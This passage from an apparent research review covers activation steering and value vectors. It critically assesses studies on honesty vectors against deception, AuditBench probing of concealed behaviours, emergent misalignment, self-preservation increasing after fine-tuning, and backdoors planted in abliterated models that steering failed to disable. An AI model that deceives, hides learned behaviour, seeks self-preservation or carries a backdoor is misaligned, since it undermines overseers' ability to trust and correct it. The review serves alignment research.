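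The study calls these results preliminary because it did not remove random directions for comparison. Comparing foundations with each other accounts for damage that affects all text alike, but without random directions there is no way to tell how large a gap would arise by chance. Nadaf's experiment on emergent misalignment included this control, and removing random directions barely changed the result.

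### Adding a direction

Shi's main causal test adds the framing direction to Qwen at the last token of the question. The outcome is the balance between two sets of answer words:

$$D = \ln P(\text{acceptable}) - \ln P(\text{unacceptable})$$

Each probability is the total for four words, such as "Acceptable" and "yes" for one and "Unacceptable" and "no" for the other. The table shows the average change in $D$ from steering across 60 questions in each group. Cohen's d is the average change divided by its standard deviation, and researchers usually count 0.8 as large.

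| Question | Right answer | Coefficient | Average change in $D$ | Cohen's d |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rule | Acceptable | +60 | +2.025 | 1.03 |
| Rule | Unacceptable | +60 | +2.877 | 1.66 |
| Consequence | Acceptable | −60 | −0.640 | −0.40 |
| Consequence | Unacceptable | −60 | −1.377 | −1.14 |

The effect is larger than 1 in three of the four groups. The coefficient of 60 is only about 14% of the typical length of an activation at that layer. At a coefficient of 40, the framing direction changed $D$ by 1.715 on average, while two random vectors of the same length changed it by 0.778 and 0.640. However, two vectors are too few to show how much the effect varies across random directions.

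Cohen's d can be large even when few answers change. A rise of 2.025 multiplies the odds of "acceptable" by about 7.6, which would raise a probability of 5% to about 29%, still well below half. For most of the test questions, the starting probability was below 10%. Overall accuracy rose only from 61.3% to 65.0%.

The vector's effect is also unclear. Shi reports that adding it makes "acceptable" more likely in all four groups, so it affects the judgement even though it barely correlates with the right answer. A separate set of results for steering at different layers contradicts this. With the same coefficient at the same layer, the change for rule questions whose answer is "acceptable" is −1.084 instead of +2.025. The study doesn't explain the difference, so even the sign of the effect is uncertain.

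Shi's argument that steering is not a general push toward "acceptable" relies on ten pairs of questions, in which the question about rules and the question about consequences have opposite answers. In one pair, a doctor has a single dose of a drug and must choose between a child and a 70-year-old who was first on the waiting list. Steering raised the number of correct answers to the rule questions from four to seven and left the consequence questions at eight. That is a change of only three answers, and a general push would also correct the rule question in the doctor example, where the right answer is "acceptable". Shi also acknowledges that the model may have been too confident in its answers to the consequence questions for steering to change them.

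### A harder comparison than random vectors

A random direction is a weak control because most directions have little to do with the decision being tested. In *Echoes of Deeds*, La Cava and Tagarelli (2026) compared a moral vector with one for pleasant events that have no moral content.

La Cava and Tagarelli had eight models, with 1 to 9 billion weights, play characters facing moral decisions. In one example, Alex has received €30 by mistake and can return all of it, half or nothing. The prompt first mentions something Alex did last week, which is good, bad or neutral and irrelevant to the money. The test paired 120 such decisions with 120 sets of past deeds. The models tended to act consistently with the past deed, whereas people sometimes treat a good deed as a licence to behave worse afterwards. The models were up to 15.4 percentage points more likely to choose the most moral option after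 a good deed than after a bad one. This difference was statistically significant in five of the models, and good deeds accounted for most of it.

La Cava and Tagarelli then took the difference between the mean activations for good and neutral histories and added this vector to the activations for prompts with neutral histories. Adding the vector at 10% of the typical length of an activation raised the probability of the most moral choice by up to 17.1 points, and subtracting it lowered the probability by up to 16.4 points. In seven of the eight models, adding the vector had more effect than describing a good deed in the prompt.

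In 14 of 16 combinations of model and sign, the moral vector changed the probability of the moral choice more than the pleasant vector did. This is good evidence against the idea that any cheerful content would have worked. However, the comparison somewhat favours the moral vector. The researchers chose each model's layer partly because the moral vector beat the pleasant one at that layer on a separate set of examples, and they never looked for the pleasant vector's best layer.

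### Changing the dose and the sign

Adding the moral-history vector made the model's choices more moral, and subtracting it made them less moral. A vector that simply damaged the model would be unlikely to do both. In one example, Gemma 2 2B decides whether to hold a friend's place in a queue for 30 minutes, 15 minutes or not at all. The probability of helping for the full 30 minutes was 30.3% without steering, 99.5% with the vector added and 0.9% with it subtracted. The researchers also rotated the letters A, B and C among the options, so the vector can't have worked by favouring one letter.

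The effect grew with steering strength, but not linearly. It levelled off in Gemma 2 9B and overshot in Gemma 2 2B when the steering was too strong. The size of the effect also depends on whether it is measured in odds or probability. In Qwen2.5-7B, adding the vector multiplied the odds of the moral choice by about 12 on average, but the average probability of that choice rose by only 0.8 percentage points. This can happen when most of the probabilities are already close to 0% or 100%. Reporting only log odds, as Shi mostly does, can therefore make a vector look more powerful than it is.

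*How Language Models Organize and Structure Moral Knowledge* also reports that adding a moral foundation's direction changed text about that foundation more than text about the others. The difference grew with the coefficient, from 0.08 at 1 to 0.61 at 5 and 3.59 at 20. This test also lacks a random-vector control, and a random vector's effect might grow with its size too. The largest coefficients push activations outside their normal range.

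Dose experiments also show that the layer where a concept is easiest to detect is often not the best layer for steering it. In seven of La Cava and Tagarelli's eight models, the layer they selected for steering differed from the layer where the direction best separated good histories from neutral ones. AxBench found a similar difference between the methods that detect concepts well and those that steer them well.

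The moral-history vectors partly transferred to 200 decisions from another collection, such as whether to cheat in an exam. In five models, adding the vector and subtracting it each changed the probability of the moral choice as intended. In the smallest model, OLMo 2 1B, both had the opposite effect. The models still had to answer with a single letter, so these results don't show what a steered model would write or do.

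### Honesty in open-ended behaviour

In *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence*, Herbster, Zborowski and colleagues (2026) tested an honesty vector on free text, a game of deception and a model with emergent misalignment. They built the vector from 50 scenarios in which Llama-3.3-70B has made a mistake, such as missing a security flaw in a code review, and the affected user asks about it. The model answered under two system prompts that differed only in whether the closing instruction was to tell the truth or to deflect. The researchers trained a probe on the two sets of answers and used it to get both the vector and a boundary between honest and dishonest activations.

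Two of their steering methods leave a token alone if its projection $\rho$ is above the boundary $m$. Below the boundary, one method moves the projection to a fixed target on the honest side, and the other mirrors it across the boundary:

$$h' = h + 2\alpha\,(m - \rho)\,\hat{v}$$

Here $\hat{v}$ is the vector scaled to length 1. In the earlier two-number example, the dishonest average projects to 0.32 and the boundary is at 1.90. With $\alpha = 1$, mirroring moves the projection to 3.48, the same as the honest average's. Herbster and colleagues set $\alpha$ to 4 in their honesty experiments, which would move the projection in this example to 12.96.

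They also fine-tuned Llama-3.3-70B on risky financial advice until it showed emergent misalignment, then steered it with the vector from the original model. The honesty figures come from MASK, a benchmark that tests whether a model contradicts its stated beliefs under pressure to lie.

| Llama-3.3-70B | Honest answers on MASK | Misaligned answers |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 56.3% | 0% |
| After harmful fine-tuning | 46.2% | 40.7% |
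| Fine-tuned, then steered to a target | 79.4% | 24.2% |
| Fine-tuned, then steered by mirroring | 74.6% | 20.8% |

Steering made the misaligned model more honest than the original model, but more than half of its misaligned answers remained. Honesty is only one part of good behaviour, and a model can recommend a reckless investment without lying. The vector evidently affects the model's honesty much more than its broader misalignment.

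Herbster and colleagues conclude that harmful fine-tuning does not rotate the honesty direction. Their experiment supports only the weaker claim that the vector extracted before fine-tuning still works afterward, which could be true even if the direction had rotated somewhat. The result is still useful because a developer could extract a vector from a trusted model and apply it to later versions.

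In the game Among Us, two "impostors" have to lie to the other players to win. Steering only the impostors toward honesty raised the other players' win rate from about 49% to 95% with the target method and 80% with mirroring. In Herbster and colleagues' tests, the target method also cut the same model's MMLU score from 82.2% to 65.8%, which contradicts their claim that neither method measurably reduces the model's abilities. They rely on that claim to attribute the higher win rates to honesty and not to worse play. Mirroring cut the score only to 78.9%, so its 80% win rate is better evidence that honesty was the cause.

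The vector also helped in AuditBench, where an AI investigator tries to discover a behaviour that a model has learned to conceal. The investigator succeeded 83% to 91% of the time when it could steer the model toward honesty and 42% to 44% of the time without steering. These tests make it unlikely that the vector only favours certain answer words. However, none of them compares the vector with a random one of the same size, so some of the change could come from disrupting what the model had learned.

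The model scored 24 out of 100 for honesty when given a system prompt to deflect. Steering both the prompt and the answer raised the score to between 62 and 77, depending on the method, but steering only the answer raised it to at most 42. Herbster and colleagues suggest that steering makes the model more honest by weakening the malicious instruction before the model starts to write. If so, much of the improvement comes from following that instruction less closely rather than from a stronger tendency to tell the truth.

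### A direction for being on the right track

Some of the clearest effects on free behaviour come from a vector unrelated to morality. In *The Value Axis*, Jiang, Kauvar and Lindsey (2026) use "value" in the reinforcement learning sense of how likely the current course is to succeed. They wrote 300 artificial conversations in which a model must rewrite paragraphs to meet a hidden requirement, such as including a dash, and receives only +1 or −1 as feedback. They computed the vector from the first paragraph after the model works out the requirement, subtracting the average activation before the word or mark that meets the requirement from the average activation after it.

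The resulting direction also tracked success on unrelated tasks. When Qwen3-8B solved competition maths problems, the model's projection onto this direction fell just before it wrote something like "Wait" and changed its approach. Steering toward high value made these changes rarer, and steering toward low value made them more common. In programming tasks, high value led to shorter solutions with fewer comments, and low value led to longer ones with rambling explanations.

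Jiang and colleagues also checked whether the vector just favours the word "yes". Steering toward high value made the model say "yes" more often when asked whether its answer would be correct, and less often when asked whether it would be incorrect. Shi could have used the same check by asking whether an act is unacceptable. The evidence for Jiang's vector includes readings, steering with both signs, and effects on free behaviour, but most of it comes from one model, and the vector may include features specific to the guessing game.

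The direction seems to track confidence in a course of action, whatever its aim. Raising the value of an option in the user's message did not make the model choose that option more often. But training can change what the model is confident about. Jiang and colleagues trained 50 copies of the model to prefer an arbitrary word, such as "grapefruit", and the share of trials in which that word had the highest value among the options rose from 21% to 36.2%. When the researchers told some of these copies to use the preferred word in the names in their code, the copies also explained their code less, as if steered toward high value.

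Jiang and colleagues leave to future work whether a model trained to prefer harmful acts becomes more confident while carrying one out. Confidence could also affect experiments on moral vectors, because a less confident model reconsiders more and so might admit more mistakes without being more committed to the truth. A simple check would be to measure how much an honesty vector overlaps with the confidence direction.

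## Whether value vectors predict what training does

A steering experiment measures a vector's effect while someone is applying it. To test prediction, researchers compute the vectors before training, use them to forecast which values training will change, then train the model and compare the results with the forecast. A vector can steer well and still forecast badly, because training doesn't have to work through the direction that steering uses, as Grant and colleagues found with the "evil" vector. Good forecasts would save developers money by letting them check a training run for side effects before paying for it.

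There is a simple reason to expect vectors to work here. *Where is the Mind?* (2026) points out that fine-tuning can have the same effect as adding a constant vector to the residual stream. If that constant is a multiple of a trait's vector, fine-tuning amounts to permanent steering. Suppose training on value A adds $\alpha v_A$ to every activation, and that the vectors for values A and B both have length 1. The activations then also move along B's vector, by

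$$(\alpha v_A)\cdot v_B = \alpha\cos(v_A, v_B)$$

The cosine similarity of two value vectors is a natural way to predict how much training on one value will affect the other. The normalised honesty vector in the earlier example was (0.95, −0.32). If the fairness vector were (0.8, 0.6), the cosine similarity would be about 0.57, so training that moved activations 2 units toward honesty would also move them about 1.1 units toward fairness. Real fine-tuning changes much more than one constant, so this prediction needs testing.

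### Training on one value at a time

Liu and colleagues tested whether value vectors predict what training does, using 66 values from Anthropic's constitution, which include giving honest feedback on creative work and helping adults with risky but legal choices. They trained four base models from the Olmo and Qwen families, with 7 to 32 billion weights, on one value at a time.

They used two training methods, DPO and supervised fine-tuning. For DPO, they first taught each model to follow instructions, using 19,748 examples unrelated to any of the values. They then trained it on the 4,000 pairs of answers they had assembled for one value. For supervised fine-tuning, they trained the base model to imitate 5,000 answers that another model had written with one value as its highest priority. They compared the two methods on the 49 values that had enough preference data.

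Each trained model then faced scenarios in which two values conflict, from a pool of 11,188. If $a$ is the model's adherence to a value before training and $a'$ its adherence afterwards, the generalisation score is

$$G = \begin{cases} \dfrac{a'-a}{1-a} & \text{if } a' \ge a \\[2ex] \dfrac{a'-a}{a} & \text{if } a' < a \end{cases}$$

If training on honesty raises adherence to fairness from 0.4 to 0.7, the score is 0.3/0.6 = 0.5, because training has closed half the gap to perfect adherence. If adherence falls from 0.4 to 0.1, the score is −0.3/0.4 = −0.75, because three quarters of the original adherence is lost. An older version of the score divided by the gap to perfect adherence even when adherence fell. A fall from 0.9 to 0.3 would have scored −0.6/0.1 = −6, and a few such outliers would have distorted the results.

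On average, training closed 26% to 42% of the gap for the value it targeted, depending on the model and method. It also substantially changed values it did not target. In the 8-billion-parameter Qwen model trained with DPO, the average score was 0.33 for the target value, and the average size of the change in other values was 0.18. In the worst case, training on one value removed 79% of the model's adherence to another.

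### Five ways to represent a value

Liu and colleagues used five methods to represent each value as a vector. Two of the methods use text embeddings, which are vectors a separate model computes to represent a text's meaning.

| Representation | How it is made |
|---|---|
| Description | Embedding of the value's written definition |
| Behaviour as text | Average difference between the embeddings of answers that support the value and answers that oppose it |
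| Persona vector | Difference in mean activations between the same two kinds of answer |
| Gradient | Average direction in which the DPO loss would push the activations |
| Weight difference | Weights of a copy fine-tuned on the supporting answers, minus those of a copy fine-tuned on the opposing ones |

For each method, the cosine similarities of all pairs of values were compared with the generalisation scores using rank correlation. Embeddings of the values' descriptions had a correlation of 0.05, little better than guessing, while the best activation-based methods reached 0.45. Embeddings of behaviour fell in between, although they came from the same embedding model as the descriptions, so much of the improvement comes from using examples of what a value looks like in practice. For example, the definitions of "substantive legal help" and "calibrated caveats" share little wording, but both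 values involve answering usefully without burying the answer in warnings.

The choice of layer made little difference to the persona vectors. Vectors extracted from the actual DPO training pairs were only slightly better than those from generic examples, and the gain was not statistically significant.

A forecast based on cosine similarity could not reach a correlation of 1, because cosine similarity is the same in both directions, while training on honesty may change fairness more than training on fairness changes honesty. Liu and colleagues calculated that the best possible symmetric forecast would reach a correlation of about 0.89.

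A correlation of 0.45 means that the vectors account for about a fifth (0.45² ≈ 0.20) of the variation in the ranking of spillover effects. If both quantities follow a bell curve, then for any two randomly chosen pairs of values, the pair with more similar vectors will show more spillover about 65% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing and about 86% at the ceiling. The vectors are therefore accurate enough to decide which side effects to test for first, but not to replace the tests.

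Little of the unexplained variation is random noise. Liu and colleagues found that scores correlated at 0.87 to 0.94 between different models trained by the same method, but at only 0.60 to 0.69 between the two methods applied to the same model. The training method therefore matters more than the choice among these models, and a vector extracted before training contains no information about the method. In the study's pilot, *may research note*, persona vectors for nine rules correlated with the outcome at 0.32, while the results of training a different model correlated with it at about 0.63.

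### Forecasts without vectors

In *Predicting how model propensities generalize out of distribution*, Hunter, Terry and colleagues (2026) tried other ways to forecast spillover among 24 traits, such as cooperation, sycophancy and power-seeking. They fine-tuned three models on 50 examples of each trait and measured how much all the other traits changed.

| Basis of the forecast | Correlation with spillover |
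|---|---|
| The same fine-tuning on other models | 0.71 |
| A system prompt that asks for the trait | 0.58 |
| The average effect of training on other traits | 0.58 |
| Claude Opus 5.5's predictions | up to 0.35 |
| Fine-tuning on examples of no particular trait | 0.34 |
| Correlations between similar traits in people | 0.32 |
| The model's predictions about itself | 0.24 |
| The same spillover in the opposite direction | 0.18 |

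These figures are not directly comparable with Liu and colleagues' 0.45 because the traits and scoring differ. The average effect of training on other traits, which Hunter and colleagues call drift, is still an important baseline. It predicted the results of training as well as prompting for the target trait did, even though it ignores which trait is targeted. In Qwen3.5-9B, drift moved the model's traits toward those of its base version, as if almost any fine-tuning undid some of the developer's earlier work. If Liu and colleagues' scores include similar drift, it could explain part of what their vectors fail to predict, because cosine similarity reflects only what two values have in common.

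The last row also shows that cosine similarity would have predicted this data poorly, because it treats both directions alike. The ceiling of 0.89 suggests that asymmetry was a smaller problem in Liu and colleagues' experiment.

Some of the spillover would have been hard to guess. Fine-tuning on cooperation made the models more willing to comply with harmful requests, and fine-tuning on claims of sentience increased self-preservation. Hunter and colleagues ran each combination of trait, method and model only once, but both effects appeared in all three models.

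### Similar maps and more robust models

Related values have similar persona vectors. Liu and colleagues compared the pattern of similarities between vectors across their eight combinations of model and training method and found an average correlation of 0.84. For a larger set of 266 values, taken from real conversations with Claude, the correlation between an Olmo model and a Qwen model was 0.82. Different models evidently relate values to one another in similar ways, though some of the agreement may arise because the models wrote their examples under the same system prompts.

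Liu and colleagues then sorted the 266 values into four groups: attunement to the user's feelings and relationships, rigour, stewardship of society's welfare, and integrity. These groups matched the effects of training better than two existing classifications did. But the boundaries of the four groups are not very stable. When they repeated the sorting with another model, the agreement between the two sets of groups was 0.24, where 0 is chance and 1 is identical.

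A map could also help developers choose values that work well together. There are almost 14 million ways to choose six values from 49, too many to train a model on each. Liu and colleagues trained an 8-billion-parameter Qwen model on 64 such sets and calculated each set's coherence, the average cosine similarity between its values. They then inserted into the conversation a reply that violated one of the values, had the user ask for more, and checked whether the model returned to the behavior it was trained on.

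Models trained on more coherent sets of values resisted better, with a correlation of 0.43 when coherence was calculated from persona vectors. When it was calculated from written descriptions, the correlation was 0.12, not statistically distinguishable from zero. Persona vectors gave stronger correlations with two other measures of robustness, 0.58 and 0.62. Coherent sets may help because they give a model more practice at similar behaviour. Six closely related values provide 12,000 examples of much the same behaviour, whereas six unrelated values provide 2,000 examples of each. Coherence also doesn't guarantee good values, since a set of bad ones can be just as coherent.

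### Forecasting from the training data

Developers often want to know what a dataset will teach a model. In *Persona Vectors*, Chen and colleagues found that how far fine-tuning moved a model's activations along a trait's vector correlated with the later change in that trait. They also used the vectors to screen data before training, by comparing the dataset's answers with the model's own answers to the same prompts. Answers that lie much further along the vector for sycophancy than the model's own, for example, are likely to teach it.

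*Character as a Latent Variable in Large Language Models* (2026) reports the same relationship for the "evil" vector. Fine-tuning on data written in the voice of an evil character moved activations further along the vector than fine-tuning on incorrect advice did, and produced more of the trait. This comparison uses activations from the fine-tuned model, so it can help monitor training but does not predict the result beforehand.

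*Where do LLM values come from* tries to forecast how training will change 265 values. For DPO data, the method subtracts the activation for the rejected answer from the activation for the preferred one, projects the difference onto each value's vector, and averages the result over the dataset. The values with the highest averages should rise the most. The researchers also tried gradients and text embeddings, and call their results "somewhat inconclusive". Activations worked better for DPO, and text embeddings worked better for supervised fine-tuning. But activations had an advantage on narrow data. For example, fine-tuning on buggy code weakened some safety-related values, which the activations partly predicted. Text embeddings did not predict this, because the prompts looked like ordinary programming requests.

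*Where Does Olmo Get Its Values?*, an earlier version of the work by Sun, Conmy and Engels, reported a correlation of 0.741 for the DPO stage of Olmo-3-7B's training. This is much higher than Liu and colleagues' 0.45, but most of the change in values came from the model refusing fewer requests. A method that detected only this would get much of the ranking right. The same problem could affect the 0.45, because many of the constitution's values concern when to help and when to decline.

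The method's predictions can be wrong because it doesn't account for what the model would have written by itself. In one harmlessness dataset, the preferred answers were safer than the rejected ones, so the method predicted that training would make the model safer. Training made it less safe, because even the preferred answers were much less safe than the model's own.

Screening also requires someone to choose the traits in advance, so it would miss a dataset that caused a problem outside those traits. *Knowingly Wrong* (2026) used eight persona vectors to compare two sets of training data that taught a model the same seven false facts in different ways. Only the sycophancy vector distinguished the two sets on every fact, by 0.24 to 0.56 standard deviations, and that difference was hard to interpret as a sign of misalignment.

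Screening works better when developers already know what they are looking for. In Goodfire's *probe based data attribution*, OLMo 2 7B learned during DPO to comply with certain harmful requests it had previously refused. Goodfire used a probe to find the training examples responsible, removed them and retrained the model. The harmful behaviour fell by 63% without a loss of general performance. This is stronger evidence than a correlation because the researchers changed the data and observed the result.

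### When the vectors appear

Vectors from a base model are useful for forecasting only if they still work after later training. In *Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining*, Moskvoretskii, Glandorf and colleagues (2026) extracted vectors for evil, sycophancy, impoliteness and humour from 17 copies of OLMo-3-7B saved at different points in pretraining, the first stage of training, in which a model learns to predict text.

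Usable vectors appeared within the first 0.22% of pretraining. They may have formed earlier, since extraction works only once the model can write coherent text showing the trait. The evil vector reached its full steering effect very early, while the humour vector was still weak at the end of pretraining.

Early vectors also steered the finished chat model, although later ones generally had more effect. DPO weakened the effects of the evil and sycophancy vectors but did not eliminate them. Results were similar in a second model, Apertus-8B, except that evil vectors from before the 13-trillion-token point in pretraining had almost no effect on the chat version.

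The earliest OLMo vectors had a cosine similarity of only about 0.3 with the final ones, which is an angle of about 73 degrees. Steering evidently works even with a large error in direction. Forecasting may need more accurate directions, because Liu and colleagues' method depends on the angles between vectors.

### Compassion after helpfulness training

A model may stop acting on a value by itself even when a vector for that value can still steer it. Seawell, Brazilek and Tidmarsh (*Helpfulness Hurts*, 2026) studied how later training affects behaviour instilled by earlier training. They started with an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 model that had been trained on 3,000 synthetic texts about compassion for animals. They then trained copies of it on general helpfulness or coding, using supervised fine-tuning or reinforcement learning. A judge model scored the models' answers to 30 English questions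 in which animals' interests were at stake, such as how a farmer should manage wild horses.

| Later training | Supervised fine-tuning | Reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness | 35.7% | 15.4% |
| Coding | 65.2% | 30.3% |

Before this training, the model scored 60.2%. Supervised training on helpfulness cut the score by about 24 points, while supervised training on coding produced a small rise that was not statistically significant. The drop also appeared in other languages, although all the later training data was in English. Seawell and colleagues conclude that training on coding preserves earlier values much better than training on helpfulness, but reinforcement learning on coding still halved the score. Their two reinforcement-learning runs also used different reward models, so they differed in more than the subject of the data.

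The loss may not be specific to compassion. The score on the test's control questions also fell from 56% to 22% after supervised helpfulness training, which suggests a broader decline in ability. Every version had received the compassion training, so there is no ordinary Llama model for comparison, and we can't tell how much of the drop would have happened without that training. The evidence about general moral reasoning is weaker still, because coding beat helpfulness by 25.5 points on 67 English questions in one run but by only 2.8 points in another run that included the same questions.

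Seawell and colleagues measured only behaviour. They suggest that helpfulness data interferes with compassion because the two overlap in the model's representations, while coding data overlaps less. Cosine similarity between value vectors is meant to capture this kind of relationship, but they write that they "do not directly measure representational geometry". Their scores therefore can't show whether a model has lost its compassion or still represents it but no longer expresses it.

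## Why the link between a vector and a value is hard to validate

Measuring activations could settle whether Seawell and colleagues' model had lost its compassion, but only if researchers could first show that a particular vector represents compassion. Passing a steering test isn't enough to show this, because many other vectors might also pass, the vector may represent several things besides the value it is named after, and the test may have measured something other than that value.

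### Different vectors with the same effect

Suppose a layer's activations have two numbers and the later layers use only the first. Adding (1, 0) then produces the same output as adding (1, 5) on every prompt and at every strength. Researchers who only add vectors and observe behaviour therefore can't determine which of the two is the value's direction. Statisticians call a quantity non-identifiable when the available observations can't determine it.

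*On the Non-Identifiability of Steering Vectors in Large Language Models* gives the general version. For a small push, the change in the model's output scores is roughly

$$\Delta o \approx c\,J v$$

where the matrix $J$ records how sensitive each output score is to each number in the activation. If some other vector $v_0$ has no effect, so that $J v_0 = 0$, then $J(v + v_0) = J v$, and adding any multiple of $v_0$ to $v$ gives another vector that steers in the same way. There are infinitely many of these. The proof covers only the linear approximation, and $J$ changes from prompt to prompt, so a direction that does nothing on one prompt may matter on the next.

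The experiments are less conclusive than the proof. *On the Non-Identifiability of Steering Vectors in Large Language Models* took vectors for five traits, such as formality and truthfulness, and added to each one a random perpendicular vector of length 1. Classifiers that scored the resulting text found almost no difference, with an average Cohen's d of 0.12 in a Llama model and 0.13 in a Qwen model. But the steering vectors were unscaled differences in means, which may be much longer than 1, so the added vectors may have been too small to matter. A second test used perpendicular vectors as long as the steering vectors and compared the raw scores for the next token. These vectors moved the scores between 54% and 105% as far as steering did. So the perpendicular directions did affect the output, in ways the trait classifiers weren't built to measure.

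So it isn't clear how many exactly equivalent vectors a real network has. The evidence better supports a looser claim, that vectors from very different sources can have similar effects. For instance, Shone and Dunlap found that the fixed vector a single neuron adds to the residual stream can steer a model about as well as trained methods.

This matters most for uses that depend on a vector's exact direction. In the two-number example, (1, −1) has the same effect as the other two vectors, but its cosine similarity is 0.71 with (1, 0) and −0.55 with (1, 5). A side-effect forecast like Liu and colleagues' would therefore predict that two values support each other or that they conflict, depending on which of the equivalent vectors the extraction returned.

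Removing a direction can distinguish between vectors that have the same effect when added. Suppose the activation is (1, 0) and later layers use only the first number. Projecting out (1, 0) leaves (0, 0), so the behaviour disappears. Projecting out (1, 5) leaves about (0.96, −0.19), which keeps 96% of the first number. A vector that works in both tests is a much better candidate than one that only works when added, though a failed removal doesn't rule a vector out, because the model may store the same information elsewhere. Extracting the vector in several ways and testing on many kinds of prompts also helps, since vectors that have the same effect on one kind of prompt may have different effects on another. Even then, the evidence better supports calling the result "a vector that makes this model more honest" than "the model's honesty direction".

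### One vector with several effects

A vector can also have different meanings at different strengths. In *Do Not Rely on the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, Hewitt (2026) used gradient descent to learn a single vector that steers a language model toward any of four tasks, including writing with negative sentiment, depending only on the steering coefficient. In a second experiment, Hewitt learned two vectors that each steer toward a different task, but whose sum steers toward a third task unrelated to either.

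The linear representation hypothesis is that a network represents high-level concepts as directions in its activation space. Hewitt's two experiments each test one part of it. The first part is that a longer vector means more of the same concept, so a text that is only probably about Monday has a smaller component along the Monday direction. The second is that a combination of concepts is the sum of their vectors, so the vector for "informal feedback" is the vector for "informal" plus the vector for "feedback".

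Scaling a vector may not scale its effect, and adding two vectors may not add their effects, because every layer of a transformer includes non-linear steps. For example, one unit in a later layer might respond only when the projection onto $v$ is between 1 and 2, and another only when it is between 3 and 4. Adding $1.5v$ would then trigger the first unit, and adding $3.5v$ would trigger the second. Another unit might respond only when two numbers are both high, and suppress whatever responds to either one alone. The vectors (1, 0) and (0, 1) would then each have their own effect, and their sum (1, 1) would have a third effect rather than the first two combined.

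There is still a good case for treating directions as linear until tests show otherwise. Simple probes and simple addition work far more often than they would if networks stored concepts in some arbitrary way, and Hewitt grants that there is a surprising amount of linear structure. La Cava and Tagarelli's moral-history vector made choices more moral when added and less moral when subtracted, and Yu and colleagues found close linear fits within the modest range of strengths they tried. *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026) adds evidence from individual neurons. A neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% or fewer of the sampled cases, and a neuron's output kept roughly the same meaning across most layers.

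One objection to Hewitt is that gradient descent can find unnatural vectors that no one would get by averaging activations on honest and dishonest text. Hewitt anticipates this and replies that averages of activations are odd too, that learned vectors steer better, and that anyone who thinks some vectors are more natural than others should say exactly what that means. *Steering Geometry* gives the objection some support, because its learned vectors, unlike its averaged ones, did not reflect the pattern of Schwartz's values. Hewitt's vectors also came from a deliberate search, so they show that such directions exist in ordinary language models but not that researchers often find them by accident.

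The risk is greatest when a method is used beyond the conditions in which it was tested. A researcher may choose a layer by testing at one strength and then fine-tune with a coefficient several times larger, or test the vectors for five values separately and then add them together. Unexpected effects of adding vectors might also explain why Jin and colleagues had trouble combining values. The remedy is to test every strength and combination that will be used, and to measure other behaviours each time, because a test that measures only honesty would miss any other effects of doubling the coefficient.

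### False findings from a wide search

A researcher who tries a vector at 30 layers and 10 strengths runs 300 tests. If the vector has no effect and each test uses the usual 5% threshold, about 15 of them (300 × 0.05) will look significant by chance. These false positives may cluster in adjacent layers and so resemble a real effect. Neighbouring layers share most of the contents of the residual stream, so a chance result at layer 12 will often appear at layers 11 and 13 too.

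*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) takes its title from a 2009 experiment in which neuroscientists put a dead salmon in a brain scanner and showed it photographs of people in social situations. The then-standard analysis identified areas of the salmon's brain as responding to the people's emotions, because it tested many locations without correcting for their number. The paper runs a similar test on BERT, an early language model, with random weights, so the model had learned nothing. The model processed 300 sentences from film reviews. Several combinations of layer and principal component correlated at the 5% significance level with whether the review was positive, and a simple probe did better than guessing.

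Correcting for the number of tests is enough to remove the false correlations. The simplest correction divides the 0.05 threshold by the number of tests, which gives about 0.00017 for 300 settings. This is strict when the settings are closely related, and it can hide real effects. A less wasteful approach is to choose the best layer and strength on one set of prompts, then run a single test on another set.

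The probe's success is a harder problem because it may not be due to chance. A network with random weights still turns different words into different activations, so a probe can detect words such as "awful" from them. Shi's probe for moral framing, which did worse than a keyword detector on reworded questions, may have had the same weakness. The paper's remedy is to repeat the whole analysis on a copy of the network with random weights and count only what the trained network adds. Other comparisons test other explanations. For example, comparing against a partly trained copy shows whether the result depends on the later stages of training.

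A model with random weights can't write text, so it is no use as a control for steering. The value vector has to be compared with other vectors, and those need the same search over layers and strengths. Almost any direction will shift a given behaviour a little at some layer and strength, so a researcher who tries 300 settings for the value vector and one for a random vector gives the value vector a large advantage. Suppose instead that the researcher finds the best setting for the value vector and for each of 19 random ones, then tests all 20 on new prompts. If the value vector worked no better than a random one, it would come first only one time in 20. With two random vectors, the number Shi used, it would come first one time in three.

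A steering direction built for a specific purpose may work no better than a random one, as happened in a recent attempt to disable backdoors. Thousands of models on the public site Hugging Face are "abliterated", meaning someone has removed the direction responsible for refusals so that the model agrees to almost anything. Whoever does this could also plant a backdoor, and a user would have no easy way to notice. In *Ghost Hunt* (2026), Harabor, Ye and colleagues tried to switch off the backdoors in 16 models with up to 8 billion weights. They built one steering direction from six questions that Anthropic had used for probes that detect sleeper agents, but it worked no better than random directions. No single steering intervention switched off the backdoor across a whole family of models without breaking them. A direction built from the backdoor's trigger did better, but a user who already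 knew the trigger would have little need for the method.

This is another direction that is good for detection but poor for steering, as in AxBench. The failure was visible because the researchers also tested the random directions. Without that comparison, any model where steering happened to help would have looked like a partial success.

Harabor and colleagues also found that multiple-choice benchmarks can miss the damage steering does to a model's written answers. A multiple-choice answer is often a single token, but in a longer answer the model computes each token from earlier steered ones, so small errors accumulate. In *Training-Free Personalisation of LLMs*, a bachelor's thesis at Delft University of Technology, Diaconescu (2026) measured how suddenly this damage can appear by steering Llama-3.1-8B and tracking perplexity, which rises as text becomes less predictable. Perplexity was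 7.7 without steering, 41 at a coefficient of 1.5 and 48,581 at 2.0, where the model was repeating itself. A coefficient of 0.6 left the MMLU score unchanged within the margin of error, but Diaconescu did not run that test at the stronger settings.

### What a model reports and what it does

Questionnaires are an easy way to measure a model's values, and several of the experiments on moral foundations rely on them. They would be a sound way to validate a vector if steering that changed a model's answers about itself also changed its behavior to match. *Representational Control over Self-Report & Behavior Coherence in LLM Risk-Taking* (Kocielnik, Song and colleagues, 2026) tested this for willingness to take risks.

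The researchers extracted vectors in nine ways. Some vectors came from descriptions of a person who likes or avoids risk, or from broader personality profiles that never mention risk. Others came from the model's own choices in risk-taking tasks, and the rest from direct instructions about how to do a task. They then steered four open models with each vector, at the same strength, while the models filled in two questionnaires and, in separate conversations, performed two risk-taking tasks. They counted an effect only if it was larger than the effects of random directions.

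| Source of the vector | Effect on behaviour | Effect on self-report | Behavioural effect left after removing word cues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Descriptions of a character | In 0 of 40 combinations | In 31 of 40 | – |
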